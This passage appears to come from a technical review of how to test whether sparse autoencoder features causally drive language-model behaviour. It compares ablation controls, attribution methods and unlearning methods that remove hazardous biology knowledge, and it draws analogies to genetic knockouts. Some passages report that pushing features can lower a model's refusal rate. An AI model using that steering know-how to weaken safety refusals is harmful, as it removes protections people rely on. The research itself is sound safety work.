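The remaining 75% of the features need not be noise or spurious correlations, though the paper describes them that way. A feature can fail the test because a similar one already carries the same information, as splitting and co-firing would produce. Strong correlations between features also force the copies to resemble the originals closely, so the test has less power to tell them apart. The guarantee on false discoveries relies on treating the activations as normally distributed, but SAE features are often exactly zero. The labels describe the sentiment of the reviews, not the model's behavior, and the paper cautions that the selected features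 may have no causal importance.

Fine-mapping assumes that the true cause is among the candidates, which is probably its least safe assumption for features. Geneticists can use reference genomes to see which variants a study missed, but nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts. The relevant direction may be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or absorption may have split it among many specific features. Fine-mapping would then assign its probability to the best available substitutes, as it does when a variant is missing. Suppressing those substitutes would remove only the part of the direction that overlaps with them.

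A partial check is to compare the features with a linear probe trained on the full activations. For the task of identifying first letters, Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE had features that matched the probe. If a probe predicts the behaviour much better than all the features together, the dictionary has probably lost relevant information. Researchers could also add the probe's direction to the regression as a candidate.

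Researchers can change how a model's features correlate by writing texts that separate them, such as texts that name a pathogen without describing any procedure. This is an advantage over working with genetic variants. In the earlier example with an expected score of 5, reducing the correlation from 0.98 to 0.5 would cut the chance of choosing the wrong feature from 31% to 0.6%. Geneticists get some of this benefit by combining populations in which neighbouring variants correlate differently. In simulations by van de Bunt and colleagues, replacing half of the European data with data based on Yoruba genomes from West Africa raised the share of lead variants that were causal from 27% to 46%.

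Even an imperfect credible set could make causal tests easier. A full dictionary has too many pairs of features to test, but a set of 15 features has only 105 pairs, few enough to ablate them all.

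## Testing whether a feature changes behaviour

Even on well-matched texts, a high score doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Researchers usually test whether it does by ablation, comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without the feature. This comparison can mislead them if they choose the wrong baseline or don't compare the damage with that from other ablations.

### The ablation procedure

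Researchers first choose a measure, m, of the target behaviour. For hazardous biology, m could be accuracy on multiple-choice questions, or the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the correct answer and a wrong one. The gap reveals changes too small to alter the model's answer. Researchers calculate m on questions they did not use to rank the features, because a feature may have ranked highly partly by chance on the original questions.

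The baseline needs care because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Suppose a researcher compares the untouched model with a run that uses the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature. Any drop in accuracy then mixes the loss of the feature with the reconstruction error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing two reconstructions:

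effect = m(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) − m(x̂)

Here x̂ is the full reconstruction, fᵢdᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and m(·) is the measure when the vector in brackets replaces the model's own activation. The effect is negative if removing the feature harms the behaviour.

The alternative is to subtract the feature from the original activation x:

effect = m(x − fᵢdᵢ) − m(x)

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) chose this version in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, a study of unlearning, because inserting the reconstruction made their models' answers worse before they had removed anything. In both versions, the two runs differ only by the feature's contribution.

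### Matched random features

Almost any change to a model's activations can lower its accuracy a little, so researchers also ablate random features and check whether ablating the chosen ones lowers accuracy more. The random features have to be active on the test questions. In the SAE that Farrell and colleagues used, so few features fire on any one token that ablating ten drawn at random would change fewer than 4% of tokens on average. Almost any set of active features would seem important compared with those ten. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) draws its random features only from those that fire on the test items.

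Activation strength also matters, because ablating a strongly active feature removes a longer vector. Hoang and colleagues matched their random sets to the chosen features in number, firing frequency and average activation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the size of the change directly, by adding features to the random set until their combined vector is about as long as that of the chosen features.

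Ignoring how much an ablation changes the activations can reverse a conclusion. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the features that fire most rarely in a trained SAE with equally rare ones in an untrained dictionary. Ablating the trained features changed the model's predictions 0.68 times as much as ablating the untrained ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant. Dividing by the size of the change assumes that the effect grows in proportion to it, but the model's later layers may not respond proportionally, so it is probably safer to compare features of similar strength.

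Some features pass this stricter test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired features that fire on a single token with random features of similar strength, and ablated both at the same positions. The single-token features usually did more damage. They scored 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means more damage in every pair. The difference was smaller among the weakest features, at 0.27 to 0.43.

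Researchers also need several random sets. A chosen set has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of doing more damage than all of 20 matched random sets by luck alone.

### Gradient attribution

Instead of ablating features one at a time, researchers can estimate all of their effects together with gradient attribution. The gradient ∂m/∂fᵢ measures how quickly m changes as the activation of feature i changes slightly. Ablation moves the activation from fᵢ to zero, so if m changed at a constant rate, the effect would be

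estimated effect = −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every feature.

The estimate fails when the rate isn't constant. Suppose m equals a feature's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher activation. If the activation is 3, a slight change makes no difference to m, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero, but ablating the feature would lower m from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients takes more computation and averages the gradient at several points between the original and ablated activations. With ten evenly spaced points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7), the gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true value of −1.

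Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the simple estimate was accurate for SAE features except in a model's earliest layers, where it was too small. They used integrated gradients to find sparse feature circuits, which are small networks of features that together produce a behaviour. Their main example was subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are". The candidates for a circuit were each feature at each position in the sentence and the SAE's reconstruction error. They averaged each candidate's estimated effect over many sentences, kept the candidates above a threshold, and selected the connections between them in a similar way.

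To check a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate set to its average value. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the full model. On sentences not used to find the circuits, about 100 candidates accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's. When the candidates were neurons, accounting for half of the performance took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

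That comparison makes the features look better than they are, because the circuits also contain reconstruction errors, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the errors from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the models. In the more convincing reverse test, ablating only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the ability, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place.

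Unlike rankings based on a text's topic, attribution accounts for the size of a feature's effect. But averaging over all texts favours features that fire often, so researchers looking for rare but decisive features should average only over the texts on which each one fires. They also need to ablate a feature to confirm a high estimate.

### Removal and amplification

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Amplification tests whether the feature is sufficient, meaning that turning it on produces the behaviour. Two imaginary features, A and B, show how the tests can disagree:

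| How the model uses A and B | Ablating A when both are active | Ablating both | Turning on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | No change | Answer lost | Answer appears |
| It needs both | Answer lost | Answer lost | No answer |

If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. An ablation can also have little effect because other parts of the model compensate for it, which is called self-repair. A null result for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

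Geneticists have a similar pair of tests. They can edit a single letter of DNA in a living cell and measure whether nearby genes become more or less active. They can also run a reporter assay, which involves attaching a short stretch of DNA to a gene with an easily measured product, such as a glowing protein, and comparing how brightly cells glow with different versions of that stretch. Laboratories can test thousands of variants at once with these assays. But the assay takes the DNA out of its normal surroundings, so researchers learn what a variant can do but not necessarily what it does in the body. Amplifying a feature on a text where it would never fire has the same limitation.

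### Class-selective neurons

The debate over whether association predicts effect began with networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's overall error. In a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

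Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this for overall accuracy but reached a different conclusion about individual classes. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses amount to only 0.1 points. Across the network, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 losses will partly reflect chance, but the affected classes usually matched what the unit responded to.

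These results are less discouraging for unlearning than they first appear, because a developer who uses it wants to damage one narrow ability and leave the rest alone. Removing the bed unit did roughly that.

Part of the original result also came from comparing units in different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed larger and larger groups of neurons from small networks, in order of selectivity. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance across the whole network, but within each layer, removing selective neurons generally did more damage, at least with the most common type of neuron. Typical selectivity differs so much between layers that pooling them hid this relationship. Rankings of SAE features usually cover one layer at a time, which avoids the problem.

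The effect of removing selective neurons can depend on the depth of the layer. In a larger network, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation can't show whether selectivity is useful, because several neurons may carry the same information. They trained networks with a loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. One network kept its accuracy when they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2% when they reduced it twentyfold. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. A network can therefore learn the task with few selective neurons. But a network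 that already has selective neurons may still depend on them, and someone removing knowledge from a trained model needs to know whether that particular model does.

### Input and output features

A language model has to recognise what it reads and choose what to write, and different features may do each job. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defined a score for each. They start from the list ℓ of 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if the model converted it straight into an output. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly, T, that are also on this list:

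S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They find the token from ℓ that the model now ranks highest, and weight its probability p by its rank r among the |V| tokens in the vocabulary:

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(with amplification) − P(without)

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes words about hair and has an output score of 0.81, but its input score is zero. Few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores were common in the last third.

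Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores before steering. On the *AxBench* benchmark, a threshold of 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly true compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* had reported for SAEs. However, their own scores were already higher than the *AxBench* ones before they filtered any features.

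The output score is a poor filter for unlearning because it detects features that directly promote particular words, while a feature in an early layer may help the model recall a fact through many later steps. When Farrell and colleagues suppressed features in layer 3, where output scores are close to zero, the model lost much of its hazardous knowledge.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, combined the two approaches. They took the 300 features whose firing differed most between harmful requests and neutral text, then kept only those that changed the model's output. All 300 passed in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 113 did in Qwen3 8B. They then amplified features to make a model refuse more often. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 features did not raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at any strength tested. Yet pushing these features strongly in the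 opposite direction substantially reduced refusals. This may have disrupted the model more generally, but the result suggests that an amplification test could reject features worth removing.

### Features that match the truth but never fire

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with 32 known features compressed into eight numbers. The model learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed along almost the same line (absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90). Bal then presented the model with one true feature at a time and ablated the matching SAE feature.

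In a repeat audit with stricter controls on randomness, a good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. A deliberately degraded SAE recovered 18, and three of those matches never fired. The abstract still gives 77%, from an earlier run in which 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 matches never fired, but most of those 17 were too dissimilar to the true features to count as recovered.

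Some matches were inert because the toy model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so it fired for one member of the pair but not the other. The inert matches had similarities above 0.98 in absolute value but with the wrong sign, so a measure that kept the sign would have rejected all of them.

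The audit gives reason for caution about choosing features by their direction, for example by comparing them with a linear probe. It is less relevant to rankings based on firing, which would never select a feature that does not fire on the target. Among the matches that did fire, closer similarity also correlated with more specific effects (0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one).

The silent matches could still steer the model. Forcing one of them to a negative value raised the output for the missing feature 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. So clamping a feature at a negative value during unlearning could strengthen an unrelated concept that lies in the opposite direction.

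Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matches that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

### Where association predicts effect

Hoang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that features chosen by when they fire can affect a model's behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 2B tasks that it had to work out from the prompt, such as copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier. In another task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words, and the model had to find one of these groups among distractors and give its label. For each task, they selected features that fired just before the answer on at least 90% of examples and did so consistently across different prompts.

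They then ablated all the selected features together, using only examples that the model normally answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows four of their 12 combinations of task and SAE design.

| Task and SAE design | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying invented rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
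| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

In all 12 combinations, removing the selected features did more damage than removing a random set did on average. For finding labels, the gap was about 19 times the standard deviation among the random sets, so chance can't explain it. But because the features were removed together, the test doesn't show that all nine are necessary. It also doesn't show that they are specific to the task. Several of them recurred in other tasks, and removing them might harm those abilities too.

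Zehavi and colleagues tested features individually. They trained language models on facts about invented authors and then tried to remove one author's facts at a time. Their score for feature q is a ratio of average activations:

s = μ_q(target author) / (μ_q(other texts) + ε)

They multiplied each activation by the length of the feature's direction, so μ_q measures how much the feature adds to the model's activations. As before, ε is a small constant. For each of ten authors, they took the five highest-scoring features, suppressed each one alone at a range of strengths, and measured how probable the correct answers still were. On average, suppressing a higher-scoring feature removed more of the target facts for the same loss of other facts.

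Some of this follows from arithmetic. If two features each add 10 units on average to activations for the target author, one with a score of 5 adds about 2 units on other texts, while one with a score of 25 adds about 0.4. Suppressing the second feature must therefore change the other texts' activations less. Only the experiment could show whether suppressing it also changes the answers about the target. The ordering was also imperfect for individual features. Zehavi and colleagues point out that the score ignores a feature's direction, so two features with equal scores can have different effects. The single-feature test included only the top five features for each author, so it can't show how much better they are than features further down the list.

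### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they changed and what they measured:

| Study | Basis for choosing units | Change | Outcome | Did association predict the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Selectivity for a class | Ablating one unit | Overall error | Barely, or in reverse |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selectivity for a class | Ablating one unit | Worst-affected class | Yes |
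| Amjad and colleagues | Selectivity within a layer | Ablating many units | Overall accuracy | Generally |
| Arad and colleagues | Tokens that activate a feature | Amplifying one feature | Words the model writes | Rarely |
| Bal | Similar direction, ignoring sign | Ablating one feature | Output for the true feature | Usually |
| Hoang and colleagues | Firing just before correct answers | Ablating 4 to 78 features | Accuracy on the same task | Yes |
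| Zehavi and colleagues | Ratio of average activations | Suppressing one feature | Target and other facts | On average |

The choice of outcome is probably the most important explanation. A feature's association with a narrow target predicts the damage to that target from removing the feature far better than it predicts the overall damage. Using the same networks and ablations, Zhou and colleagues found that this association had little relationship to the loss of overall accuracy but a clear one to the loss of accuracy on single classes.

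Removing features in groups also helps, because removing one of several redundant features may have little effect while the others remain. The label used for selection matters too. Hoang and colleagues chose features that fired when the model was about to answer correctly, which are more closely tied to the behaviour than features that fire on texts about a subject. No study has varied these choices one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

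Farrell and colleagues suppressed features in groups and measured answers to questions about the target, so any effect they found is more likely to be real. Their list could still contain many features that contribute nothing.

### One feature, different effects

An effect measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. To see whether the changes pointed the same way, they calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of contexts:

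C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ), summed over all i ≠ k

Here Δᵢ is the list of changes in context i, and n is the number of contexts. A value near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

Only three of the 239 features selected across the prompt-based tasks had a single stable direction. The researchers also examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of those with enough data to judge, five of 7,715 had a stable direction in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and six of 1,750 in the third. These counts depend on the thresholds for calling a direction stable, but effects that varied along several directions were far more common in every SAE.

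A feature can have a consistent function even if removing it changes different tokens in different prompts. A feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so removing it will affect different tokens. Similarly, suppressing a feature for France might make a different country more likely in one sentence and a different language more likely in another.

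Unlearning doesn't need a stable direction as long as the correct answer becomes less likely each time, but it should be tested in several formats. A feature that lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions may have a different effect when the model writes a laboratory protocol.

### SAEs with random parts

Comparing the chosen features with random features from the same SAE can show whether they are special within that dictionary, but not whether the dictionary itself captures concepts that the model uses. To test the dictionary, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values and the rest trained as usual. With the decoder frozen, every feature keeps a random direction, and the only thing training can change is when each feature fires.

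When the researchers used the best five features to identify a concept in text, the partly random SAEs scored only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. They were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. A third version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points, matched ordinary SAEs and sometimes did better. According to Hoang and colleagues, the partly random SAEs were also about as good as fully trained ones for editing a model's behaviour.

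A feature can therefore separate two sets of texts, and a group of features can change the model's answers, even if the SAE has not found the model's own concepts. This weakens the argument that suppressing SAE features must be precise because each one represents a single concept. But if removing nine features destroys an ability and removing matched random sets does not, the nine together still carry something the model needs for that ability, whatever researchers call them.

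A useful control for unlearning would be to repeat the procedure, from ranking features to suppressing them, with a partly random SAE. If this removed as much hazardous knowledge with the same loss of other knowledge, the learned features would not have made the method more precise.

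## Removing the features: strength, compensation and recovery

After choosing which features to suppress, researchers have to decide how strongly to suppress them and on which texts. The strength affects what an experiment can show, because clamping a feature well below zero does more than remove it.

### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues did a case study of feature 9163 using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. In this question, the feature fires mainly on the correct answer, A. They clamped the feature at values from 0 to −200 and recorded the probability of each answer.

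At clamp values between 0 and −5, the model still chose A with near certainty. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and the probability of C, a wrong answer, rose correspondingly. By about −20, the model chose C with probability above 0.99. Stronger clamps barely changed the answers but raised the model's loss on general web text by several orders of magnitude. That loss had started very low. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed the same down to at least −30.

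If f is the feature's normal activation and d its direction, a clamp at −20 shifts the activation vector by

−(f + 20)d = −fd − 20d

The term −fd is ordinary ablation, which had no noticeable effect on its own. The answer changed only with the additional term, −20d, which is almost twice the size of the feature's largest recorded contribution.

The push could have worked in two ways, and only the first would count as removing knowledge. Other features, or the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may carry related information along the same direction, and the push may have cancelled it. Or the push may have moved the activations to values that never occur in normal use, so that later layers could no longer process the question properly.

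Clamping a feature could have few side effects even if the feature doesn't carry the knowledge being removed, because the clamp applies only where the feature fires. Even a very disruptive clamp would do little damage on texts where the feature is inactive. Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features that fire on the same question. Some had no effect and some changed the answer with large side effects, while only biology-related features changed it with few side effects. This may be because the biology features carry the knowledge, or just because they fire on fewer unrelated texts.

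A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, but the clamped model chose C with near certainty. When the researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders, it got 19 wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other features and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. A model that is wrong in all 24 orders isn't guessing, and a specific wrong answer may have replaced the correct one.

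### Ten features against retraining

The retraining method in their comparison was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It adjusts the weights so that activations on forget texts turn towards a random direction, while activations on retain texts stay close to their original values.

Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features in Gemma 2 2B by clamping them to values from −1 to −100. Suppressing 10 features increased loss on general text less than suppressing 20 or 50. RMU and feature suppression reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to similar levels. Feature suppression reduced accuracy more than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but appeared to increase loss less on general web text, so which method is better depends partly on the measure.

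The test partly measures skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers counted only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. The older model, Gemma 2B, did this for 172 questions. But for 39 of them, it also chose the right answer in every order when the researchers deleted the question and left only the options. This is possible because the options contain clues. The longest one is correct in 42% of the WMDP-bio questions, and "All of the above" is usually correct.

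A low score can also have causes other than forgetting. After RMU, Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25% whatever it knew, if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options.

Farrell and colleagues therefore tested whether their method was only detecting biology and then disrupting the model. Each time a chosen feature fired, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and added more loss than clamping the chosen features, so the directions of the chosen features mattered. In Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the chosen ones.

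In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used a public SAE at layer 3 and selected features by how often they fired. In Gemma 2B, they used their own SAE at layer 9, selected features by gradient attribution, and discarded any that harmed unrelated answers. Any of these differences, or the change of model, could explain the conflicting results. At least in Gemma 2B, the clamp's success doesn't show that the chosen features carried the knowledge.

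### Suppressing features only in context

Later methods kept the large clamps but applied them more selectively. Khoriaty and colleagues tried two versions. "Clamp Prime" slightly raises the activation a feature must reach before the clamp applies. "Refusal Clamp" uses the selected biology features only as a detector. If any of ten features fires above 0.05, it sets to −500 a different feature, which an automatic labelling system had associated with refusal.

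Refusal Clamp reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 58.6% to 27.2%, slightly below RMU's 31.5%. This is the clearest evidence that detection and disruption can be enough to lower accuracy, because the method does not change the biology features, and a negative clamp on a refusal feature should, if anything, make refusal less likely. In an adversarial test with one question, both this model and the RMU model produced gibberish.

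To compare methods, Khoriaty and colleagues measured how much of its accuracy above chance a model retained:

R = (accuracy afterwards − 0.25) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

They capped R at 1 and multiplied the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge lost. Refusal Clamp scored 0.88 × 0.935 = 0.82, and RMU scored 1 × 0.81 = 0.81. By this measure, Refusal Clamp lost 12% of its general accuracy and RMU lost none, although the paper lists having fewer side effects than RMU as one of its contributions.

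Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole input instead of single tokens. Their method, dynamic guardrails, calculates

ρ = tokens on which at least one selected feature fires / all tokens

and intervenes only if ρ is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 5% of retain passages exceed it. Suppose it is 0.1. A 50-token question on which the features fire on three tokens has a ρ of 0.06, so the model runs as usual. If they fire on ten tokens, ρ is 0.2, and the method clamps every selected feature on all 50 tokens, including those where none of them fired.

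When Muhamed and colleagues clamped the same features without the context check, clamps stronger than −100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions. With the check, the model kept more than 99% of its accuracy on those questions.

To select features, they compare the average squared activation on forget and retain texts. They justify this with a theorem, in which zeroing feature j changes the model's output by an amount proportional to

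‖uⱼ‖² × average of fⱼ²

Here uⱼ measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. It cancels out in a ratio between forget and retain texts, so a feature with almost no effect on the output can still have a very high ratio. The theorem also assumes that uⱼ is the same in every context, but in the experiments by Hoang and colleagues, very few features had a stable effect. The selection rule therefore still measures association.

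One of their experiments suggests that the context check matters more than the exact choice of features. They selected 20 features by searching an online catalogue for descriptions related to biology, without using any forget or retain texts. With a suitable threshold, this version still outperformed RMU and the method of Farrell and colleagues. But features for biology in general would probably also activate on harmless biology questions, and the check for side effects did not include any.

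Their better evidence for precision comes from a test with closely related texts. They trained Gemma 2 2B on the Harry Potter novels, then tried to remove knowledge of the novels while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about them. The score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the encyclopedia score rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The model's ability to reproduce passages word for word fell much less, by 45%. RMU reduced the score for knowledge of the novels only to 32.6.

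### Writing the change into the weights

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp. CRISP, the method by Ashuach and colleagues, instead trains the model to stop activating the selected features on forget texts. The training minimises the average of

aᵢ + λc

where aᵢ is the activation of a selected feature on a forget token and c is the average activation of all features on that token. Two further terms keep the model's activations close to the original ones on harmless biology and on a small set of sentences meant to preserve fluent writing.

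CRISP pushes the features towards zero, not below it, yet it removed far more than zeroing feature 9163 did. One likely reason is that training changes more than the selected features. The term λc also penalises overall activity on forget texts, and training can reduce a feature's activation by changing earlier computations that affect many other things. CRISP's success is therefore weaker evidence about any single feature than an ablation would be.

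The methods' scores are comparable only within each study, because the studies used different questions:

| Study and model | Method | Hazardous biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B (chat) | None | 100% | 100% |
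| | Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| | Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 46.3% |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 60.3% |

Accuracy starts at 100% in the study by Muhamed and colleagues because they used only questions the original model answered correctly with the answer options in every order. They also reported the strongest unlearning that kept at least 99% of general accuracy, a strict limit that probably restricted how much RMU could unlearn. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, RMU brought Gemma 2 2B close to chance but reduced general accuracy more. Much of the apparent advantage over RMU therefore depends on how much general accuracy each study allowed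 the methods to lose.

CRISP's advantage over RMU is clearest on ordinary biology. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school and college biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. CRISP also preserved fluent writing about biology better than RMU, although its fluency score fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. One feature that CRISP suppressed in Gemma 2 2B had a label relating to flowers but also fired on viral replication. Another had a label relating to financial crises but also fired on poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing either feature could therefore affect unrelated subjects.

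Neuron pruning is a simpler permanent change. A neuron with activation aⱼ adds aⱼwⱼ to the model's activations, where wⱼ is its list of output weights. Setting wⱼ to zero removes that contribution on every input and needs no extra code when the model runs. But pruning can't be limited to certain contexts, and a neuron shared between concepts stops contributing to all of them. None of the three comparisons in the table includes pruning. The nearest method that Muhamed and colleagues tested, selective synaptic dampening, weakens individual weights. Within their limit on lost general accuracy, it left 99.4% of the hazardous answers intact.

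### Knockouts that look normal

If zeroing a feature changes nothing, the model may not use the feature, other features may carry the same information, or later layers may have offset the loss. Geneticists face a similar problem when an organism without a certain gene looks healthy. They can learn more by comparing this knockout with a knockdown, which temporarily reduces the gene's product without changing the DNA. In zebrafish, researchers often knock genes down with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that attach to messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which the cell makes a protein.

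*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews many cases in which knocking down a gene caused harm but knocking it out did not. In zebrafish, knocking down *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a disabled *egfl7* gene have no obvious defects. The mutant fish produce more of some related proteins, called Emilins, and the knockdown fish do not. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes the same pattern for *bag3*. Knocking it down led to severe heart failure in zebrafish embryos, while knockout embryos developed normally and had more of a related protein, Bag2.

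In many of these cases, losing the protein does not trigger the compensation. In mouse cells without the gene for β-actin, a related actin gene became more active and stayed that way after researchers restored β-actin. The leading explanation is that the mutated gene produces faulty mRNA, and the cell's breakdown of that mRNA raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the breakdown to the increased gene activity. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* notes that mutations that leave no mRNA do not cause this response, but that the exact trigger is still debated.

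Compensation can also depend on timing and species. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found compensation in human nerve-cell precursors early in their development, but not in more mature cells or in the adult zebrafish brain. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes the reverse in some zebrafish, with compensation in older mutants but not younger ones. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no compensation in wild yeast.

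Sometimes the knockdown is misleading instead, because a morpholino can be toxic or interfere with other genes (an off-target effect). *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype* cites a comparison of more than 20 zebrafish genes in which about 80% of the effects seen in knockdowns were absent in mutants. *Genotype to Phenotype* reports that researchers largely attributed such differences to off-target effects before evidence for compensation appeared.

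Applying the knockdown to an animal that already lacks the gene can distinguish between the explanations. Any harm it still causes must come from something other than losing that gene. In *egfl7* mutants, the morpholino caused few or no defects, which supports compensation. Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, got the opposite result with the fruit fly gene *pkm*. Mutant flies developed normally, but knocking the gene down stopped development, even in flies that already lacked it. They concluded that the knockdown was probably affecting other genes.

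Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020) developed a related control in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*. They alter the site where the morpholino attaches, in a region where small changes are unlikely to affect the gene's activity. The gene should still work, so any harm the morpholino still causes is off-target.

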